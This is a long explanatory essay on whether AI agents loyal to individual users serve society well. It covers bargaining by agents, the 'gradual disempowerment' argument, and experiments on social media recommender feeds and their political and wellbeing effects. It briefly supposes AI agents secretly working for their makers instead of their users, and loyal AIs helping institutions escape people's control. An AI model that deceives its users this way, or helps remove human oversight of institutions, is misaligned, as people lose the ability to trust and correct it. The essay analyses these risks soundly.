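### Where bargaining breaks down

Coase's argument assumes that people can pay for what they value. Suppose the neighbour cares about quiet as much as before but has only £20 to spare. They can no longer buy silence if the drummer has a right to play, but they can still refuse £30 for it if they have a right to quiet. The law now determines whether there is any drumming, as well as who pays. Krier accepts that starting rights matter and would leave them to existing law and democratic politics. For some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would have agents cast equal votes instead of bidding.

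Agents will be unequal too. Krier suggests that governments give people vouchers for an agent, much as they provide public defenders. But Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and small advantages could add up over thousands of deals a day. Equal budgets would not prevent this, because a better agent gets more out of the same budget.

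Krier expects agents to be especially useful when many people each suffer a little. A factory can ignore 10,000 residents if organising them costs more than they would win, but their agents could immediately form a coalition and name a joint price. However, someone first has to detect the harm and trace it to its source. Sensors can do this for diesel fumes, but if flattering chatbots make people slightly less willing to apologise to one another, the people who never receive an apology won't know whom to charge. Some harms are also too great for any payment to put right. Krier leaves engineered pandemics to the state, since someone planning to release a pathogen does not want to bargain.

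Bargaining also leaves out people who have nobody to bargain for them. In Krier's street, an adult's agent protects the child with asthma from passing trucks. If the adult smokes indoors, an agent loyal to the adult won't charge them for the smoke. People who will be born in the next century have no agents or money, and they can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to them. A guardian could represent them, but the guardian's AI would have to work out what is good for people who can't tell it what they want, and aligning AI to individual users doesn't solve that problem.

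Even people who are present and well represented may hold out for more. Suppose a developer is willing to pay up to £120,000 to build beside three houses, and the owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000. That maximum is £30,000 more than the £90,000 the owners would accept in total. But if each owner can veto the building and receives whatever they ask for, each has a reason to ask for more than they would accept, and the deal may collapse.

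Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. The owners privately enter their minimum prices, and software combines them into a single offer that pays everyone the same amount, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. But if all three owners must agree, each must receive at least £60,000, and the developer won't pay the total of £180,000. The most demanding owner also sets the price for everyone, so owners may still gain by exaggerating. Krier would also tax owners on the price they name, which makes naming an absurd price expensive but also penalises anyone who loves their home. A law could let two owners outvote the third and compensate them, but the third owner would lose the right to refuse.

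Markets therefore need help from other institutions. Korinek and Balwit list four ways to regulate AI for the good of society: markets, social norms, laws and architecture (the design of the systems). Society can enforce existing norms on the people who develop and operate AI. It can also write new norms for the AI itself.

### What if institutions no longer need people?

These remedies depend on institutions continuing to serve people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions do so partly because they need people's work and consent, and that AI may remove that need.

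People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. Companies need workers, and they make what those workers want to spend their wages on. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP went to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Ideas depend on people too, so a harmful idea that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them.

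If AI does this work better and more cheaply, all of these influences weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed their labor or taxes.

This could happen even if every AI is loyal. AIs might faithfully serve the companies and ministries that use them, while those institutions gradually become less responsive to what people need. An army of AIs that always obeyed its commander would be individually aligned, but it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Loyal AI therefore protects people from concentrated power only if power is already fairly widely spread.

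Bargaining would also work less well. The drummer's neighbour could buy quiet because they had money and could expect a court to enforce the deal. People whose work nobody wants may have little to offer, and a state that does not need them would run the courts they would have to rely on.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, gives a rough guess that such scenarios are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It also raises the question of whether people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge.

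Another reply is that somebody will own the AIs. Shareholders don't want to lose control of their company, and a loyal AI adviser would warn them before they gave it away. Power might then end up with a few people, but people would still hold it. However, if one company keeps people in charge of its decisions and a faster rival doesn't, the rival may win, and the first company's owners may understand why they are losing. Like the users of the booking site, they need an agreement that binds everyone, which good advice alone does not provide.

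Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict and resistance. People respond to what they expect, so the prospect of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies that profit from replacing workers will use the money to influence politics and public opinion.

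Jedlička is right that people are unlikely to accept all this quietly. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so resistance would be most effective early, when the harm is hardest to see. There is little direct evidence about what would happen later. Many countries support pensioners whose labour they don't need, but no country has had to do this for nearly everyone.

### When would it be enough?

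Individual alignment and good institutions would together be enough if all of these conditions held:

- Agents act on what their users would want after reflection, and not merely on what they click or approve. A market can't correct a bid that misrepresents what someone needs.
- Everyone affected by a decision has a capable agent or guardian, with enough money or credits to bargain.
- Users can tell when an agent is really working for its maker, and can take what it has learned about them elsewhere.
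- Courts or automatic payments enforce agreements. The law forbids harms that no payment could put right, and prevents a single hold-out from blocking what nearly everyone wants.
- People keep control of governments and large companies even when these no longer need their work.

Better AI could help with most of these. Agents could make legal advice cheap, for instance, and help expose corruption, as Krier hopes. Keeping control of governments is harder, because people would have to secure it while their work and consent still give them leverage. Some researchers therefore propose "full-stack alignment", which would align institutions as well as AIs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest first measuring quantities such as AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, so that people can see how much influence they are losing while they can still act.

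## Why are recommender systems a test case, and what have they shown?

Recommender systems are a good test of whether software that learns from people's choices improves their lives and societies. These programs select and order items, such as posts, videos or books, for each user, and they determine much of what billions of people see online. They also have a much longer record than personal AI agents, for which most of the evidence comes from simulations and from trials that lasted a few weeks.

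### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens a social media app, the software typically builds their feed in four steps:

1. It gathers candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and popular posts from accounts they don't.
2. It predicts how this user would react to each candidate, based on what they and similar users did before.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results to give the post a score.
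4. It sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

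A simple version with three predictions would be

score = a × chance of a like + b × chance of a reply + c × expected minutes of viewing

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a minute of viewing has a weight of 0.2. The table shows how three posts score when a reply has a weight of 1 and when the company raises that weight to 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score (reply = 1) | Score (reply = 5) |
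|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | 40% | 5% | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| A cooking video | 20% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| An angry political post | 10% | 15% | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

The angry post moves from last place to first, although the predictions about the user are the same. The formula has no term for anger, but people often reply to posts that annoy them, and the company may only have wanted more conversation. Companies test such changes by showing different versions to random groups of users and checking which version keeps people coming back.

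### Why study feeds?

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that social media had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and that a typical user spent more than two hours a day on the platforms.

In a 2019 essay, Vendrov and Nixon argued that aligning recommender systems was one of the best causes to work on, mainly because the lessons would probably help with aligning more advanced AI. They called a recommender aligned if it serves what users would want with more information and more time to think. Recommender companies hold the largest records of real human decisions and have enough users to learn quickly whether an idea works. Their systems also have to withstand constant manipulation, for instance by intelligence agencies trying to influence elections. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1 to 10 per cent of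 the alignment problem for AI with general human abilities, though Vendrov had "very low confidence" that such numbers meant anything.

Researchers also know roughly what these systems maximise, so they can see how the measure fails. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened with clickbait. Early recommenders often favoured whatever people were most likely to click on, which rewarded catchy headlines on poor articles. Companies then began to count how long readers stayed on the page. Later, many paid people to label clickbait and trained software to recognise it, which worked better.

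Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this repeated revision, but in practice it has been slow. Stray and colleagues point out that each correction can take months or years, and that companies often start only once a problem is widespread and tend to notice problems that affect their own designers. A correction can also cause a new problem. For example, rewarding time spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make an app more addictive.

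Recommender systems affect both individuals and society, so researchers can look for both kinds of failure in the same system. People who never use them can also suffer, as when a navigation app sends traffic through a quiet neighbourhood. Lehman told Filan that the systems behind social media, YouTube and TikTok are among the "big levers of society". Lehman also noted that engagement and ratings are easy to measure, but that it is much harder to learn which experiences people will be grateful for years later.

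### Whom does a feed serve?

Social media companies earn money from advertisers, who pay for users' attention. The feed serves the company, and a feed that keeps people scrolling through advertisements may be doing what the company wants. If users suffer, this could show only that the company's interests differ from theirs. An assistant that worked for the user might not have the same problem.

This is a serious objection to using feeds as evidence about individual alignment, but it doesn't rule out all of that evidence. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a company that wants only to make its users happy still fails, because it can see only what they do. To judge a real feed, we have to ask whether the harm would remain if the company cared only about its users' interests.

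Feeds are also much narrower than AI assistants. They choose among existing items and learn mostly from passive behaviour. Stray and colleagues observe that the most troubling side effects come from products such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, and that many problems ease when people say clearly what they are looking for, as they do with a search engine. People can make requests to an AI assistant in plain language, so it has better evidence of what they want than a feed does.

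Vendrov and Nixon worried that people would come to trust AI because their feeds served them well, even though the methods behind those feeds might fail in more capable systems. They also warned that a company able to turn down anger in a feed could turn it up, or suppress anger that people have good reason to feel, such as anger at a government's failure to prepare for a hurricane.

Their essay originally presented harms from recommenders, including damage to relationships and political radicalisation, as established. In 2021, after a reader objected, they added a note calling the evidence for specific harms "quite weak and speculative". Researchers have since run much larger experiments.

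### Do people want what the feed shows them?

The most direct test of the individual gap, the gap between what people choose and what is good for them, compares what a feed selects with what its users say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, along with the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. They judged the emotions in each one, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

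The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, which made them a little happier. But the political tweets it chose were angrier, and readers wanted them less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the engagement figures conflicted with what users said they wanted.

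This suggests a gap between people's choices and their wishes, though a smaller one than critics of social media often suppose. The comparison covers a single moment, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. People's answers about single tweets are also an imperfect guide to what is good for them.

Milli and colleagues then asked what a feed would look like if it followed users' stated wishes. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. The new feed contained less anger and less hostility between political sides, and readers felt happier. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the feed included fewer tweets from that side.

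So a feed that served each user's wishes more faithfully might also leave people hearing less from their opponents. Successful individual alignment could therefore cause collective harm, even without advertising. The evidence for this is weak, because the new feed was drawn from only twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. With more tweets available, users might have picked polite ones from people they disagree with.

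### Quitting and cutting down

Experiments that pay people to stop using social media come closer to showing whether it is good for them than asking them about tweets does. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, in which people gave up one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. A comparison group gave it up for only the first of those weeks. At the end, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

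The experiment had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The emotional state of those who quit for longer improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If we picked one person at random from each Facebook group, the one who had quit for longer would feel better about 52 per cent of the time. In one review, the average psychological treatment improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook improvement. The Instagram result also missed the team's preset standard of evidence once they corrected for testing many outcomes.

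People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The experiment therefore mainly compares these platforms with other apps, and it provides little evidence of how people would feel if they spent those hours with friends. Allcott and colleagues could also study only people willing to leave for $25 a week. Some of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, but the outside academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

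These results bear on the individual gap because each participant stopped while nearly everyone they knew carried on. The average harm is very small, but the results suggest that many users would feel slightly better with less of something they use every day.

Telling people to cut down on social media has not worked well. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers asked young adults to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Across more than 870 participants, mental health did not improve. But the vast majority of those with a limit exceeded it, so the experiments are better evidence of how hard it is to cut down than of what cutting down would do.

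A different experiment, reported in a 2026 Brookings paper, offered people an optional tool for setting their own limits, and 89 per cent of them used it. They used social media less than the comparison group, and the difference lasted. They lost less sleep to their phones, went over their intended time less often, and reported slightly better wellbeing. Afterwards, they were willing to pay to keep the tool.

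This is some of the best evidence that people's behaviour differs from what they want on reflection, as in the Kleinberg model. It is also encouraging for individual alignment, because a loyal assistant could offer such a tool and most people would apparently accept it.

Most of this research comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) cites early signs that the effects differ elsewhere and describes a planned experiment in many countries.

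### A trap that nobody can leave alone

People may also use a platform mainly because everybody else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok and Instagram to put a price on three ways of giving up the app for four weeks.

The method gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw a sum of money, and a student chosen for the study would be paid that sum to quit if it was at least what they had asked for. Asking for more than they needed could not raise the payment, and might mean they got nothing. For the last question, the researchers also let students give up money to make the whole group quit. The table shows the average answers.

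| What happens for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student quits | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| The student quits after the other participants at their university have been asked to quit | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The third row suggests that TikTok makes the average user in the sample worse off, although an economist who saw only the first row would conclude that it makes its users better off.

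Both can be true because one question compares using TikTok with a campus where nobody uses it, and the other compares it with quitting alone. If life on a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24, because the average user would pay $24 for a campus without it. Quitting alone is worth $55 less than that, or −$79, because the average user would need to be paid $55 to do it. Staying is better for each student than quitting alone, so each student stays, and an assistant that served one student perfectly would recommend staying too.

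The second row shows why an informal agreement to leave might not hold. The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to quit when the other participants had been asked to quit too. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that the problem may be more than poor coordination, since people could be tempted to use the app whatever the others did. The ten agents on the booking site were in the same position.

Other answers support this. When the researchers asked users who wished the platforms didn't exist why they still used them, the most common reason was fear of missing out. Most non-users would also pay for everyone else to stop using them. The researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, and the average user still wanted money to accept a shutdown for everyone. This makes it less likely that the students were merely expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies.

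The result is much weaker for Instagram than for TikTok. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay to have everyone quit the platform, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user would want to be paid about $10 to accept everyone quitting. Yet when asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok.

The sample was also far from typical. About half of the users who started the surveys refused to take part in the quitting study, and those who refused may value the apps more. The researchers had told students that a university-wide shutdown would happen if two-thirds of their university joined. Participation never came close to that, so no shutdown took place, and the researchers acknowledge that this approach may border on deception. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of a shutdown at about 45 per cent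 on average, and those who thought it more likely were no less willing to pay for it.

If being the only one without Instagram were as bad as the students expected, people who quit alone should have felt worse. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, they felt slightly better, and the improvement seemed largest among women aged 18 to 24, a group that resembles much of the student sample. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fear of missing out may be mistaken. If so, part of this collective trap is an individual error, which a good assistant could help someone discover by suggesting a month off. But students care about more than their mood, and someone who felt fine after quitting might still regret missing the parties that their friends arranged online.

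Advertising cannot explain the whole trap, because Bursztyn and colleagues show that it can arise even among fully rational people with perfect self-control, if each new user makes life worse for those who stay out. Companies can deepen the trap, though. For example, iPhones show messages from other phones in green, which may help sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to have one. A company that worked only for its users would drop such features, but its users could still be worse off as a group.

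### Feeds and politics

The political effects of a social media app matter to people who never open it, since they live under the governments its users help elect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic feed or to one that showed the newest posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

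Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. On a combined measure of political attitudes, the two groups differed by 0.12 standard deviations. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2026) that such effects are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks and people have been using these feeds for years.

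Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear after people switched to a chronological feed. Only about a quarter of users had initially chosen the chronological feed, and they might also have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

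If this explanation is right, it creates a problem for any AI that learns from its user's choices, even choices that look deliberate. Milli and colleagues treated whom someone follows as a deliberate choice in their comparison, but a feed can influence that choice and later use it as evidence of what the user wanted all along.

The algorithm did not measurably change users' wellbeing, party loyalties or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election also switched users to a chronological feed. They spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues likewise say there is only weak evidence that recommenders trap people in "filter bubbles" of agreeable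 opinions.

Other experiments did find effects on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues note that giving up Facebook in 2018 reduced it. Several feeds that researchers designed to reduce polarisation in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) also did so. In the Twitter audit, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side straight after reading the political tweets selected by the algorithm. Such reactions may fade quickly, or feelings about parties may be too settled for a few weeks of different posts to change them.

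The small and null results count against the claim that ranking for engagement is a main cause of political hostility. They can't rule it out, because each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. If politicians and journalists have learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm shows such posts to more people, those posts also reach people with chronological feeds, and comparing them with people who have algorithmic feeds will miss the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to change the feed for a whole community and wait to see whether people post differently.

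## What happens when recommender systems are built for other goals?

Several companies have changed their feeds for all users to serve goals other than engagement. Researchers have tested more ambitious designs on a smaller scale, and those outside the companies can change the feeds of only a few thousand volunteers.

### Changes the platforms made themselves

Companies usually change a recommender's goals in three steps, according to Stray and colleagues' review of early cases. First, they name what they want more or less of, such as "healthy conversation". Then they find a way to recognise it, often by training software, as they did with clickbait. Finally, they adjust the recommender until it appears more or less often.

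Spotify, for example, was concerned that a few stars would get most of the listening, so it defined a fair playlist as one that included artists at different levels of popularity. A Dutch media group changed its news recommender to promote fresher articles and to increase the share of its articles that was recommended to at least one reader. Both goals describe what the software recommends, so a company can meet them without learning whether its users are better off. Researchers at Telefónica came closer to measuring that. They matched the suggestions in a health app to each user's personality, such as by recommending social activities to extroverts, and Stray and colleagues report that this could meaningfully improve wellbeing.

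Facebook tried something similar for its whole News Feed. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told its product teams to stop focusing on "relevant content" and help people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). The feed would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and brands. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that their material did less for people's wellbeing.

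Software can't observe whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook counted likes, comments and reshares and gave each a weight. It built the first version in just over a month. In an internal note quoted by CNN Business, someone at Facebook asked how the company could use "rigorous research and science" to choose the weights in so little time. A spokeswoman replied that a lot of research had gone into the change and that Facebook had tested several versions.

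People comment on and share posts that anger them, so the new ranking spread those too. Facebook's data scientists described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news in memos that The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained. They found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. Other parties in the EU, Taiwan and India said the new ranking had "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*.

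In 2021, Stray and colleagues noted that Facebook had published nothing about how the change affected users' wellbeing. Some results have since appeared in leaked documents, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects. Facebook kept the old ranking for some users for six months, then surveyed 100,000 people. General wellbeing was the same with either ranking, but 0.5 per cent more people gave the highest satisfaction rating with the new one.

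By that measure, the change had almost no effect, good or bad. But the survey could not detect the harm that the parties described, because people who kept the old ranking also read posts by the same politicians. Facebook had chosen a sensible goal but measured it poorly, and the people who wrote the posts adapted to the measure.

The business didn't suffer. Changes to the feed in late 2017, before the January announcement, had already reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5 per cent. Yet chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg told investors that "our business is strong", Fortune reported. Later corrections met more resistance, and Zuckerberg opposed some of them for fear of reducing engagement, according to the Journal. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

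### Asking people what they want to see

A company can survey its users to learn whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys to rank items. They question a small random sample of users, train a model to predict how any user would answer about any post, and add the prediction to the post's score.

In the earlier example of three posts, the angry political post scored 0.93 and the holiday photos 0.69 after the company raised the weight on replies. Suppose the company now adds to each score the predicted chance that the user would call the post worth their time. If that chance is 20 per cent for the angry post and 60 per cent for the photos, the scores become 1.13 and 1.29, and the photos come first.

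The predictions are rough but can still be useful across millions of posts. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained about 4 per cent of the variation. When Facebook used a "worth your time" survey to rank political content for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher user retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

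Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" favour different posts, and the company decides which to ask. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made the company's own judgment look like that of its users.

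Milli and colleagues found that a simulated feed that followed users' stated wishes could also show them less from the other political side. Users had rated each tweet only as one they wanted, didn't want or felt indifferent about, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke the ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, the feed satisfied users' stated wishes just as well, contained much less divisive material and no longer reinforced echo chambers. When people don't mind which of two posts they see, a feed can therefore choose the one that is better for everyone else without making their own experience worse.

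Because language models can judge what a post says, users can now give recommender systems more detailed directions. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds as they read, using 78 values such as wisdom and usefulness. Another system, Bonsai, builds a feed from the user's description of what they want. Such systems might correct the mismatch Petrova (2026) describes in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*. A study of X found that its feed favours posts that conflict with its users' stated values, perhaps because users reply to posts they dislike and the software counts those replies as interest.

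Getting people to use the controls is difficult. On most platforms, only a few per cent of users touch any control beyond following accounts, and writing instructions takes more effort than pressing a button. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72 per cent turned the option on, but when it hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Neither figure measures how many people prefer a feed without like counts, but the company's choice of default clearly mattered more than most users' opinions.

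But a few active users can improve the feed for the rest. People on Facebook use positive reactions about 200 times as often as negative ones. Facebook trained a model on signals such as the "x" that dismisses a post, and used it to rank everyone's feed. Users then rated posts as worth their time 3.3 per cent more, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

### Posts that both sides like

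Better surveys and controls help a feed serve its reader. Bridging-based ranking is meant to serve a social good by favouring items that win approval from people who usually disagree.

On a hypothetical platform, 80 per cent of users lean left and 20 per cent lean right. The table shows what share of each group approves of each of three posts, and each post's score under two methods.

| Post | Left | Right | All users | Lower of the two groups |
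|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult aimed at the right | 80% | 5% | 65% | 5% |
| A report on repairs after a flood | 55% | 50% | 54% | 50% |
| An insult aimed at the left | 5% | 85% | 21% | 5% |

A ranking by overall approval puts the insult aimed at the right first because the left has more members. The bridging score in the last column puts the flood report first and treats the two insults alike. Real systems can do this without knowing which party each user supports. Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts, uses past ratings to identify raters who tend to disagree, and promotes notes that raters on both sides find helpful. Twitter's researchers found that people rated such notes as more helpful. Facebook found in 2020 that comments popular with a politically mixed audience contained less bullying and more respectful language.

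But a bridging score measures agreement, and some things deserve attention before people agree about them. If the left-leaning majority has no interest in a real injustice suffered by the minority, a post about it will score as badly as the insults, while a comforting falsehood that everyone likes will score well. Companies would therefore need to combine the bridging score with other measures of quality.

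### Turning down hostility

Other designs use the content of posts rather than approval. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested one on X during the 2024 American election campaign in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted each participant's feed and sent the posts to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and distortion of political facts. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. Hostile posts initially made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

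For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds. All 1,256 people who completed the experiment rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees, before and after.

People who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Chance alone would produce differences this large about 4 per cent of the time. The team estimates that differences of this size match about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People who saw less hostility also felt 5 points less angry while scrolling, on a 100-point scale, but their emotions over the whole week did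 not measurably change. Three-quarters of participants noticed no difference in their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The first version of the paper found no significant effect on time, likes or reposts. But in the published version, people with calmer feeds spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they reacted slightly more often to the posts they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*.

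### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A week is too short to show whether such effects last. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, and altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The organisers assigned 9,386 Americans to either a normal feed or one of five new feed designs, three chosen from entries to a competition and two of their own. The table shows the effect of each design on hostility between parties, in standard deviations.

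| What the extension did | Effect on hostility |
|---|---|
| Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
| Did the same, and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | No clear effect |
| Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | No clear effect |
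| Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less hostility, with an average of −0.027. At that average, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less hostile than a randomly chosen person with a normal feed about 51 per cent of the time. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Over the long term, the gap has grown by about that much every two and a half years. Trust in other people rose slightly, but wellbeing, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not measurably change.

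The fourth design comes closest to the usual definition of bridging, and it had no clear effect. But it used a language model's guesses about what each party would value rather than real users' reactions, so the result is only weak evidence against bridging itself.

Participants spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers don't know why. The paper's subtitle, *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, fits X better than Facebook or Reddit. But the losses were small, and the gain on X suggests that its existing feed was not the best one for keeping people there.

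Users with altered feeds did have a slightly worse time on the platforms, scoring 0.038 standard deviations lower on an index of good and bad experiences. An assistant that served only its user might reasonably have refused these feeds, since they made that user's time online slightly worse to improve relations between strangers. But the added news and the challenges to stereotypes accounted for most of the bad experiences. The design that moved insults down the feed reduced hostility without detectably worsening users' experience.

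*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* argues that such a feed would have larger effects if a platform adopted it for everyone. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. Less hostile users would also share less hostile posts, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. What happened at Facebook after 2018 supports this last point, but also suggests that some of them would learn to write whatever the software classifies as compassionate.

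William Brady and colleagues avoided the limits of a browser extension by building whole feeds on Bluesky, a social network that allows this. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the same election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest first, and one ranked toxic posts and posts from constant posters lower. Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. After the election, users with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed.

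The engagement feed also made people think their network was more hostile to the other party, but it didn't change how much they posted, liked or shared. Bluesky's users lean left, and enjoyment is not the same as time spent or revenue. Still, this trial and the best of the Challenge's designs suggest that a feed can be less hostile without being less pleasant.

### Books that change people

Joel Lehman has tried to build a recommender that would help people grow. He chose Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books, because its data can cover years of one person's reading and its reviews sometimes describe how a book affected the reader. A system trained on this data might learn which book could matter to someone with a particular history, even if that person would never have searched for it.

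Lehman first tried ranking books by the share of reviews saying that the book had changed the reviewer's life. Self-help books filled the top of the list, including some by the motivational speaker Tony Robbins. Some of these may have changed people, but Lehman suspects that others get readers excited about a new idea and change little afterwards. Filan added that a book that has changed your life is quite likely to be self-help, although most self-help books won't change your life.

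Suppose 4 per cent of a self-help book's reviewers say it changed their lives, against 1 per cent for a great novel. Ranking by that share puts the self-help book far above the novel, even though 96 per cent of its reviewers didn't report such a change. Self-help readers also often start out wanting to change, and may be readier to say that they have. Many write their reviews soon after finishing, too early to know whether anything has changed. A better test would look at the same readers some years later, perhaps at whether their reading took a new direction.

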